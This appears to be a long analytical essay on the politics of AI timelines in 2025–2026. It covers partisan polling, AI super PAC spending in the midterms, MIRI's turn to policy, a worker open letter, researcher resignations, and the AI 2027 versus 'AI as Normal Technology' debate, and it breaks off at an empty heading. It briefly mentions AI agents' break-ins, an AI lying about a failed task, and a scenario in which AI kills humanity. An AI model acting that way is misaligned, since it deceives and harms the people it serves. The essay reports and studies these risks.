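If AI had become a partisan issue, a voter's party would predict their view of it. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The June 2026 survey sampled 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

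In the June 2025 survey round of 5,023 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, show that the Democratic share had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share had fallen by nine points since 2023.

The parties seemed at the time to have converged, and in February 2026 RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) concluded that AI had not become a partisan issue. A poll of 1,000 registered voters the next month gave this some support. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Pluralities in both parties said limited regulation was riskier, Republicans by slightly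 more.

Other polls suggest that Democrats were overtaking Republicans in hostility to AI. NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Ranked Brief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* gives the party breakdown, in which Democrats were much more hostile to AI than Republicans. Two polls from October point the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports one by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos.

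| Source and date of poll | View | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | 48% | 42% |
| Ranked Brief, February–March 2026 | Negative view of AI | 33% | 56% |
| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about half | about three-quarters |
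| The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 47% | 63% |
| The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | High risk that AI will cause human extinction | 24% | 40% |

The questions in the table differ, so it does not show a trend. Questions that pollsters repeated are better evidence. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, based on a survey of 5,119 adults. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, and people generally trust a government more when their own party runs it, so this reversal may have little to do with AI.

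Companies' reputations have also become more partisan. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris Poll, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which the Trump administration had cut off from government work in 2026, had only a one-point gap that year. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, so the newspaper exaggerates when it says that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI companies.

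Republican and Democratic voters still agree on some AI policies. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll, including most people in each party, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found in its exit poll that most Republicans, like most voters, opposed a new data centre in their area. Neither party had a secure lead in public trust on AI. A *New York Times*/Siena poll in September found that voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on the issue by 42% to 40%, a gap that World Journal's *紐時民調：選民對處理AI議題信任度 共和黨領先民主黨* notes is within the margin of error. By early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a small Democratic advantage, though many people were unsure or trusted neither party.

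Voters have therefore begun to divide by party over how they feel about AI and the companies that make it, but much less over what they want the government to do. None of these polls included a question about when AGI would arrive, so they cannot show whether views on timelines have become partisan. The closest was a question about extinction, which worries Democrats more than Republicans. Although left-wing magazines dismiss AI as autocomplete, 40% of Democrats see a high risk that it will kill everyone.

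### The rival committees and the 2026 elections

In August 2025 supporters of the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It copied a committee that the cryptocurrency industry had used to punish its opponents in 2024, and it has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Its donors include Andreessen and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and takes money from Anthropic. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* explains that the two groups disagree mainly over state AI laws, which the industry's supporters want a single federal law to override.

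NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, while the industry group Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 won, with two races still uncalled. Leading the Future's higher win rate means little, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI.

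The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had written the state's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Miller and colleagues attribute his defeat to Big Tech's money, but Public First outspent Leading the Future, so money is at best part of the explanation.

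The victory may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. Brockman had given $25 million in 2026 but withdrew a planned second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race. In October, Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

Both networks then grew cautious. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI committees were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. By his count, as relayed by HR NEWS, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

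In November the Democrats won control of Congress, which Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes partly to voters' anger about data centres. Committees allied with the industry spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in the general election. They spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, by different counts, and she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes Brad Carson of Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning, and the side that crypto and AI committees supported had lost nine of them.

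Carson had an interest in that reading, and several Republicans his group backed also lost. Democrats did well across the country for many reasons, so nobody can say how many votes the AI issue changed. White's count also combines AI with cryptocurrency, and the main cryptocurrency committee spent far more. The clearest gain for supporters of regulation was in the House, where Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won seats with Public First's help.

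The committees do not represent the left-wing critics or the right-wing Skeptics very well. OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to build extremely capable AI, and the money on each side came largely from people who think they will succeed. In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. Republicans who took the industry's money did not always support its positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the committee's donors opposed.

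## People who expect AGI soon and leave slow work behind

People who expect extremely capable AI soon supplied much of the money that AI's supporters and critics spent on the 2026 midterms. They also withdraw from long-term commitments. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 may give up a long research programme, a degree or a pension because there seems to be too little time. Andrew Ng left the dangers of AGI alone for the opposite reason, that there seemed to be plenty of time.

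### MIRI puts politics ahead of research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, concluded that this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. It later spent years on mathematical theory and then on a programme with more engineering. In December 2020 its leaders admitted that this programme had largely failed.

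In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research. It now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI hoped the halt would last "a very long time".

GPT-4 made some of MIRI's researchers more pessimistic, but the institute made the change mainly because it had lost hope of anyone solving alignment in time and had gained some hope in politics. Policymakers and the public had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than it expected. It still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. Short timelines alone do not explain the change, because MIRI already had them. In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of its researchers, the median estimate for AGI was nine years away, though one researcher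 said 52.

MIRI also wanted the halt partly to make room for slow work. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares thought that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by copying minds onto computers, and let the smarter people who resulted solve the problem. One reader argued that scientists should start building up that field at once, so that it would be ready to use a pause. Another replied that the field was many decades from success, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years away.

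One MIRI staff member dissented in a footnote to the announcement. This person thought research was what the institute did best in the medium and long term, and expected persuading AI company leaders to achieve more than regulation in the next one to three years. A reader predicted that MIRI would fail at politics and succeed only in discouraging people from technical research.

Readers also disagreed about peer review. One asked why MIRI, which needed to convince governments, published its main arguments on the forum LessWrong. Another answered that academic publication was ten to a hundred times slower than writing for the press. A third replied that MIRI had held its views for decades, so it could have found the time. The objection is fair, because an organisation that always expects to run out of time will never submit its arguments to outside experts.

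By December 2024 the institute was doing some alignment research, "though much less than before", as one of its communications staff wrote in a forum discussion started by the user Roko. It had also set up a team to study how governments could regulate AI.

### What a six-year project is worth

Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, and a piece of research is worthless unless someone finishes it first. If the yearly chance is *q*, the chance that AGI has not arrived after *t* years is (1 − *q*)^*t*. The median arrival, *m* years away, is the point at which this reaches one half. It follows that 1 − *q* = (1/2)^(1/*m*), and the share of its value that a project of *t* years keeps is

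(1/2)^(*t*/*m*).

Suppose the yearly chance of AGI arriving is constant. With a median of three years, the chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every three years, so a six-year project has a 25% chance of finishing first. With a median of 24 years, about where the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI if it comes this century, the project has an 84% chance (the fourth root of one half). The yearly chances of AGI arriving are about 21% and 3% respectively.

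| Years needed to finish | Median 3 years away | Median 9 years away | Median 24 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 93% | 97% |
| 4 | 40% | 73% | 89% |
| 6 | 25% | 63% | 84% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 10% | 42% |

For a researcher choosing between projects, the six-year project has to be about 3.2 times as valuable as a one-year project under the shortest timeline (79 divided by 25), but only about 16% more valuable under the longest. Two scientists with different timelines can therefore agree completely about which work is better and still make opposite choices, without either being careless or caught up in a group.

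A student wondering whether to finish a four-year degree can use the same table. With a median of three years, there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives before graduation, and with a median of 24 years, an 11% chance. But leaving is less risky than it sounds, because a student who takes leave can often come back.

The middle column fits the median forecast of MIRI's researchers. On that forecast, a six-year programme would still have had a 63% chance of finishing in time, which is hardly a reason to give up, while a thirty-year programme would have had about a 10% chance. MIRI's despair therefore depended at least as much on how hard it thought alignment was as on when it expected AGI.

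Real forecasts do not have a constant rate, and this matters most when the median is short. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive between two and four years from now should value the six-year project at nothing. Someone else may think that today's methods will either succeed within three years or fail, in which case AGI will take decades. If they give even odds, their median is also about three years, but the project keeps nearly half its value. A three-year median can therefore justify anything from 0% to 50% of the project's value. The institute's experts gave AGI only about a one in five chance of arriving by 2039. Spreading that chance evenly over the years leaves the project with about 90% of its value, close to the 84% in the simple model.

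The assumption that unfinished work is worthless is also too strong. A half-finished project may have trained people who can move to other work, and AI tools may speed up the rest of it. Some work stays useful after AGI arrives, such as writing laws, building institutions or clarifying what people want from the technology. If such work keeps half its value, the 25% becomes 62.5%. But a new cancer drug may keep very little, either because AGI would quickly find a better one or because nobody would be left to take it.

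Pensions need a different calculation, because saving too little could be a much worse mistake than saving too much. A 35-year-old whose median forecast for AGI is nine years away would give about a 10% chance that it has not arrived by the time they are 65. In that case, having saved nothing would leave them old and poor, whereas saving would have meant only missing some holidays if AGI had arrived. Anyone who expects AI to make labour worthless but investments valuable should also save more.

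### One timeline, two camps

People who believe AGI is near disagree about how to respond. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks that people in AI safety have increasingly split into two camps. One camp wants to race to superintelligence "safely". Its members consider superintelligence inevitable, usually because of commercial competition or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. The other camp says that nobody should race, because the result could be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal.

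Both camps signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, but they split over the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence and which Steve Bannon also signed. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that lifting the ban would require "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific agreement. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the statement, and none did.

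According to Tegmark, people in the racing camp tend to favour voluntary commitments, while people in the other camp want binding standards like the ones for medicines. He is firmly in the second camp, and some people in the racing camp would object to his description of them. A person can think a race is already under way, wish it were not, and still want careful people near the front. Tegmark says that people who work for AI companies can be in either camp. One employee told him that he would have signed the 2025 statement if he had not feared the effect on his career.

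Effective altruists are divided as well. In an informal online poll with 39 votes, 13% wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted some kind of pause now, and 21% wanted one if a particular threshold was crossed. Only 5% wanted to speed up development in a safe American laboratory. A critic of the movement replied that its large donors and main organisations mattered more and were not among the voters.

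### What 1,200 employees could agree on

In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that their companies could soon automate AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

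*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a reader saved that day, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 are from Anthropic staff and 330 from OpenAI staff. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Dean Ball of OpenAI, and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser who was by then a consultant to Anthropic.

Seventy people added comments, and many had short timelines. Michael Tontchev of Meta expected superhuman AI within three to ten years. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. But they drew very different conclusions:

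- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thought the current pace was not yet dangerous.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted America to keep its lead, while Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China.
- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

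The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports similar disagreements. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

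The statement could attract so many people because its signatories were asking only for an option. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorses the request and takes the signatures as proof that many employees expect automated research soon and are terrified of what may follow. Some of the comments do sound terrified, but others are cautious or hopeful, and a data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Because people chose whether to sign, the list also cannot show what share of employees expect AGI soon.

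Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories wanted outside help. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. If that describes the industry, companies need someone to enforce a deal, and learning that their rivals are frightened too will not help.

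But a company whose leaders think that racing could kill them might be glad to slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. In that case the obstacle is mistrust, and a public list of worried employees is useful in itself. Schulman and a Google engineer, Jeff Klingner, both gave this reason for signing. In either case, companies would need a way to check that their rivals had slowed down.

### Why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

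Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, signed the statement as an employee of Anthropic. He resigned six weeks later, on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, mostly at OpenAI. Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* (2026) reports that he had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety.

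Coxon, who was leaving Tegmark's racing camp, described it in a thread on X that NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* quotes at length. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that no one else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

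Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he did not resign. His forecast is milder than the headlines that combined it with Coxon's. It runs to 2036, not 2030, and if the risk is somewhat above 10%, survival is still much more likely.

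Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger, so their timelines cannot explain why one stayed and the other left. Their jobs may explain it, and both could be right. Coxon's work made models more capable, so if he thought the race was the problem, he could stop contributing to it by leaving. Hubinger works on making models safe, and if he left, the company might move just as fast but with less care.

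People who stay argue that someone will build the technology anyway, and that it matters who takes part. Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should stay quiet because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to demand different conditions. Employees can make demands without resigning, as Hubinger and the signatories did. But those who stay have to be careful what they say in public about their employer, and some accept this as a reasonable trade for influence.

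They also have money at stake. A commenter on the post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked how the writer could feel comfortable taking shares in the company. The commenter argued that someone who helps judge whether an AI is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if it isn't. Coxon avoided part of this problem. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in it would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

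Explaining why he left, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared that competition would make it do so later. He suggested a temporary ban on improving models, although Forlini (2026) complained that he did not say what people were supposed to do about his warning. Coxon did not explain how to bring about such a ban.

Coxon did get attention. His post had over 150 million views within two days, although Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had said much the same. According to Texas Public Radio, the post helped prompt Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. It may have, but Amodei had already signed the July statement, and the break-ins by AI agents that summer had alarmed the companies before Coxon said anything.

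Outsiders barely noticed the disagreements. The Defense Department responded that month with a post that began "Americanism, not effective altruism", as though everyone who feared superintelligence belonged to one movement.

### Whether short timelines spread by deference

Short timelines can easily spread inside AI companies without anyone checking the reasons for them. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon's account of colleagues who agreed that the next year or two was "crunch time for humanity". A newcomer who hears this every day may come to believe it, and may find it awkward to say they expect AGI in 2060. But colleagues can also agree because like-minded people applied for the same jobs. MIRI describes its staff as sharing "a loose set of intuitions" about the challenges of smarter-than-human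 AI, so their similar timelines may partly reflect who chose to work there.

People who defer to others adopt the views of those they trust. This can lengthen their AGI timelines, as it does for Scott Alexander, or shorten them.

Defenders of short timelines can also point to pressure in the other direction. Academics told Field and colleagues that they could lose funding or respect for talking about self-improving AI. Coxon said that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and admit their fear in private. Nearly a quarter of the signatories on the saved copy of the July statement are anonymous, which would be odd if expressing such worries brought only rewards, though they may have feared their employers more than their friends. A person who changes their mind when trusted colleagues do may be learning from them, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with sceptics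 and worried experts suggested.

Both pressures probably exist, one mainly at AI companies and the other mainly at universities. At least one MIRI researcher could give an estimate of 52 years when most colleagues said less than ten. To find out how much the surroundings matter, someone would have to ask people for their timelines before they joined such a place and again a year later, then compare their answers with those of people who had seen the same evidence elsewhere.

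## Two groups with opposed timelines who looked for common ground

Many people at AI companies who expect AGI soon work mainly with others who expect it too. In 2025, three of the best-known forecasters of rapid progress instead worked with two of their best-known critics, and in November they published a list of eleven things both sides believed.

### Fast research or slow institutions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story, with specific dates, of how AI might lead to superintelligence within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-authors included Scott Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Lifland said in a podcast interview that the group thought no good existing scenario followed events all the way through (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

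In the story, AI agents learn to do all the programming at a leading company and then all of its research. As long as people do some of the steps, those steps limit the pace. If AI did half the work on a project instantly, the project would still take half as long as before. Once AI can do every step, human speed no longer limits research, although computing power still might. Each generation of AI then builds a better one in less time. The scenario goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In one of its two endings, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, AI kills all humans by the mid-2030s to make room for more solar panels and data centres. In the other, people slow development down.

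Kokotajlo and colleagues presented the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation. But if events followed it, people would have to act before AI took over AI research. The group has since called for an industry-wide pause in developing the most advanced AI, followed by an international agreement (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" two weeks after the scenario, by coincidence. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, they restate their thesis that AI affects society only after a long series of steps. A company builds a model with a new ability, someone turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step has its own speed limit. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained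 "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. In their view, an AI that improved its own design would not remove such obstacles, because they lie outside it.

On this view, the speed of research matters less because people have many chances to shape AI's effects as they put it to use. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "resilience", meaning that institutions should be able to respond to harms nobody foresaw instead of trying to predict or prevent them all. Their outline also makes reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy. Stephens quotes it in *AI as Normal Technology*, a blog post named after their essay.

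Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they compare it to electricity and think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks. Their argument does not depend on AI research stalling. When GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, interest in their essay surged. They called this strange, since one product release should not have changed anyone's view of the next few decades. White House advisers who took GPT-5 as proof that AGI was not imminent could not have cited the essay in support.

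Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between the two accounts, such as AGI in 2045 with moderately fast effects, does not work, because the accounts disagree about what causes what and a mixture may contradict itself. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

### A workshop that failed to find a disagreement

The two sides had already tried arguing in writing. Alexander published a long response to the essay, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought he mostly talked past them. For instance, Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that humans evolved on the savannah, where nothing rewarded perfect forecasting, so there was no reason to think they had reached the limit of forecasting ability. But Narayanan and Kapoor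 had meant people with training and tools, including AI, so the limits of the unaided brain did not affect their prediction. They declined to answer him line by line because they expected to talk past him too.

They preferred moderated conversations and had held eight to ten of them over the previous year. In a live conversation, each person can find out immediately what the other means. The participants also edit the conversation before making it public, so they can ask stupid questions without embarrassment.

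In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop where members of both groups spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who was there, then brought together Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another author of the scenario. He drafted an article from his conversations with them, and they rewrote it until everyone was satisfied. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

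The article defines "strong AGI" strictly, as systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until such systems exist. They expect people to move to other tasks as AI takes over particular ones, and progress to speed up without exploding. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived and came into use within ten years, the result would not be normal at all.

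They also thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Both could happen because a system can do well on average and still occasionally make mistakes that no travel agent would make, such as failing to book the flight and then lying about it. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the scenario's authors agreed "only barely".

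The shared policies are more specific than "be careful". Both groups want:

- companies to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to test models during and after training
- legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers
- governments to hire people who understand AI
- no AI in autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres
- governments to watch for any company rapidly improving its AI in secret

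They also favour the spread of useful AI products through the economy, partly because people learn about AI by using it.

The remaining disagreements are mostly about what happens later, but some are about how to read evidence that already exists.

| Question | Authors of the scenario | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI come about? | Companies automate AI research | Through a long feedback loop with the real world |
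| What do benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence of how near automated AI research is | Little about whether AI can do the job |
| When will AI stop bungling simple errands? | Probably within ten years | Probably much later |
| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Only while it is fairly weak | Yes, and it does not look especially hard |

### What would change their minds

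Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI is built and in use within a decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalled Narayanan saying in an interview that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This third test has the advantage of an early date, but people could argue for a long time about what counts as "fairly general".

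They are also turning their project for testing AI agents into an early-warning system that would report when agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work. If little changed after that point, this would support their claim that institutions set the pace, while rapid change would count against it.

The AI 2027 team puts more weight on what happens inside AI companies. It tracks how much AI speeds up programmers and compares events with its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. If progress stayed well below the scenario's pace, or AI stopped speeding up programmers, the team would have to move its dates later.

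These tests could leave both sides claiming to be right. Faster research at an AI company would shorten the forecasters' timelines, while Narayanan and Kapoor could say that nothing had changed in hospitals or law firms. A reader of the joint article asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The article contains no agreed list of such evidence, though its authors wrote that they were still working together on measures that would distinguish between the two futures.

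### One policy for both timelines, and one that divides them

A policy is worth having under both timelines if it does some good whichever is right and its drawbacks are small enough that nobody will much regret it. Outside inspection of AI companies is a good example. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed this mostly to AI helping with the research, though people remained in control of the process.

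People who expect AGI in 2027 learn from this, before the models responsible are released, that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and people who expect slow change get a measurement of the present, which Narayanan and Kapoor say the field badly lacks. If the acceleration fades, the work will have taken only a few people's time. But Anthropic had invited METR and could decide what to publish. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them because the details could help others go faster. A law could require every leading company to admit inspectors, which is roughly what the joint article recommends.

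A pause in training new models is different. Suppose a two-year pause would cost the world two years of improvements in medicine and everything else. It is worth having if

(reduction in the chance of catastrophe) × (harm of catastrophe) > (cost of the delay).

Someone who thinks companies are about to build an AI they cannot control might expect the pause to cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. They should support it if a catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as the delay. Someone who thinks the danger arises when people use AI, and that ordinary safeguards can deal with it, might expect a cut of 0.01 percentage points. For them to support the pause, a catastrophe would have to be more than 10,000 times as bad as the delay.

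Some people think extinction is that bad, so the second person might still support a pause. But the officials enforcing it could otherwise spend those two years protecting banks and power stations. If that work would prevent more harm than the pause, the pause would make the world less safe. Inspection is mildly useful under both views, while a pause could be vital under one and harmful under the other.

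Policies that suit only slow change fail for the opposite reason. A ten-year programme to retrain workers, or a plan to let courts and regulators adjust as cases come up, makes sense if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. But either would come too late if AI goes from automating research to superintelligence in a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

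### The dates move back, then forward

Many readers took the year in the scenario's title, 2027, for its authors' *median*, the date by which they thought AGI as likely as not. It was their *mode*, the single most likely year. The two can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

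AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts up to January 2026. Later updates used different milestones, so the rows below are not a single series. A "superhuman AI researcher" means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
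|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half. Several newspapers made the change look larger by comparing the old mode with a new median. Some also mistook the output of a model using Lifland's estimates for Kokotajlo's opinion. The *Guardian*'s headline said that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for the possible destruction of humanity.

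Marcus announced that the scenario had "officially been postponed". He wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or at any time in Trump's second term, and that the country had built its policy and economy around a fantasy. Sriram Krishnan at the White House was also angry. Marcus had criticised the scenario from the start as thinly reasoned fiction, and he complained that popular podcasts had promoted it without letting him reply. He could fairly say that its authors now expected AGI later, and that Kokotajlo, with a median of 2030, no longer thought it likely this decade. But that median still leaves a substantial chance of AGI before Trump leaves office in January 2029, so the modest change in the odds did not justify Marcus's certainty.

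The forecasters were partly responsible for this. Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028 before they published a scenario called *AI 2027*. They did not add a note explaining the difference to its opening page until November 2025, and they concede that they had not reported their old medians very prominently.

The dates then began to move earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) opened with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

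The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They all now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

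That is a big change to base largely on one partly redacted report about one company. Mowshowitz thought the direction was right but worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asked why people had needed METR to tell them what AI companies had been saying for months. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar complaint about GPT-5, when people drew the opposite conclusion from a single event.

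### Whether revising in public is punished

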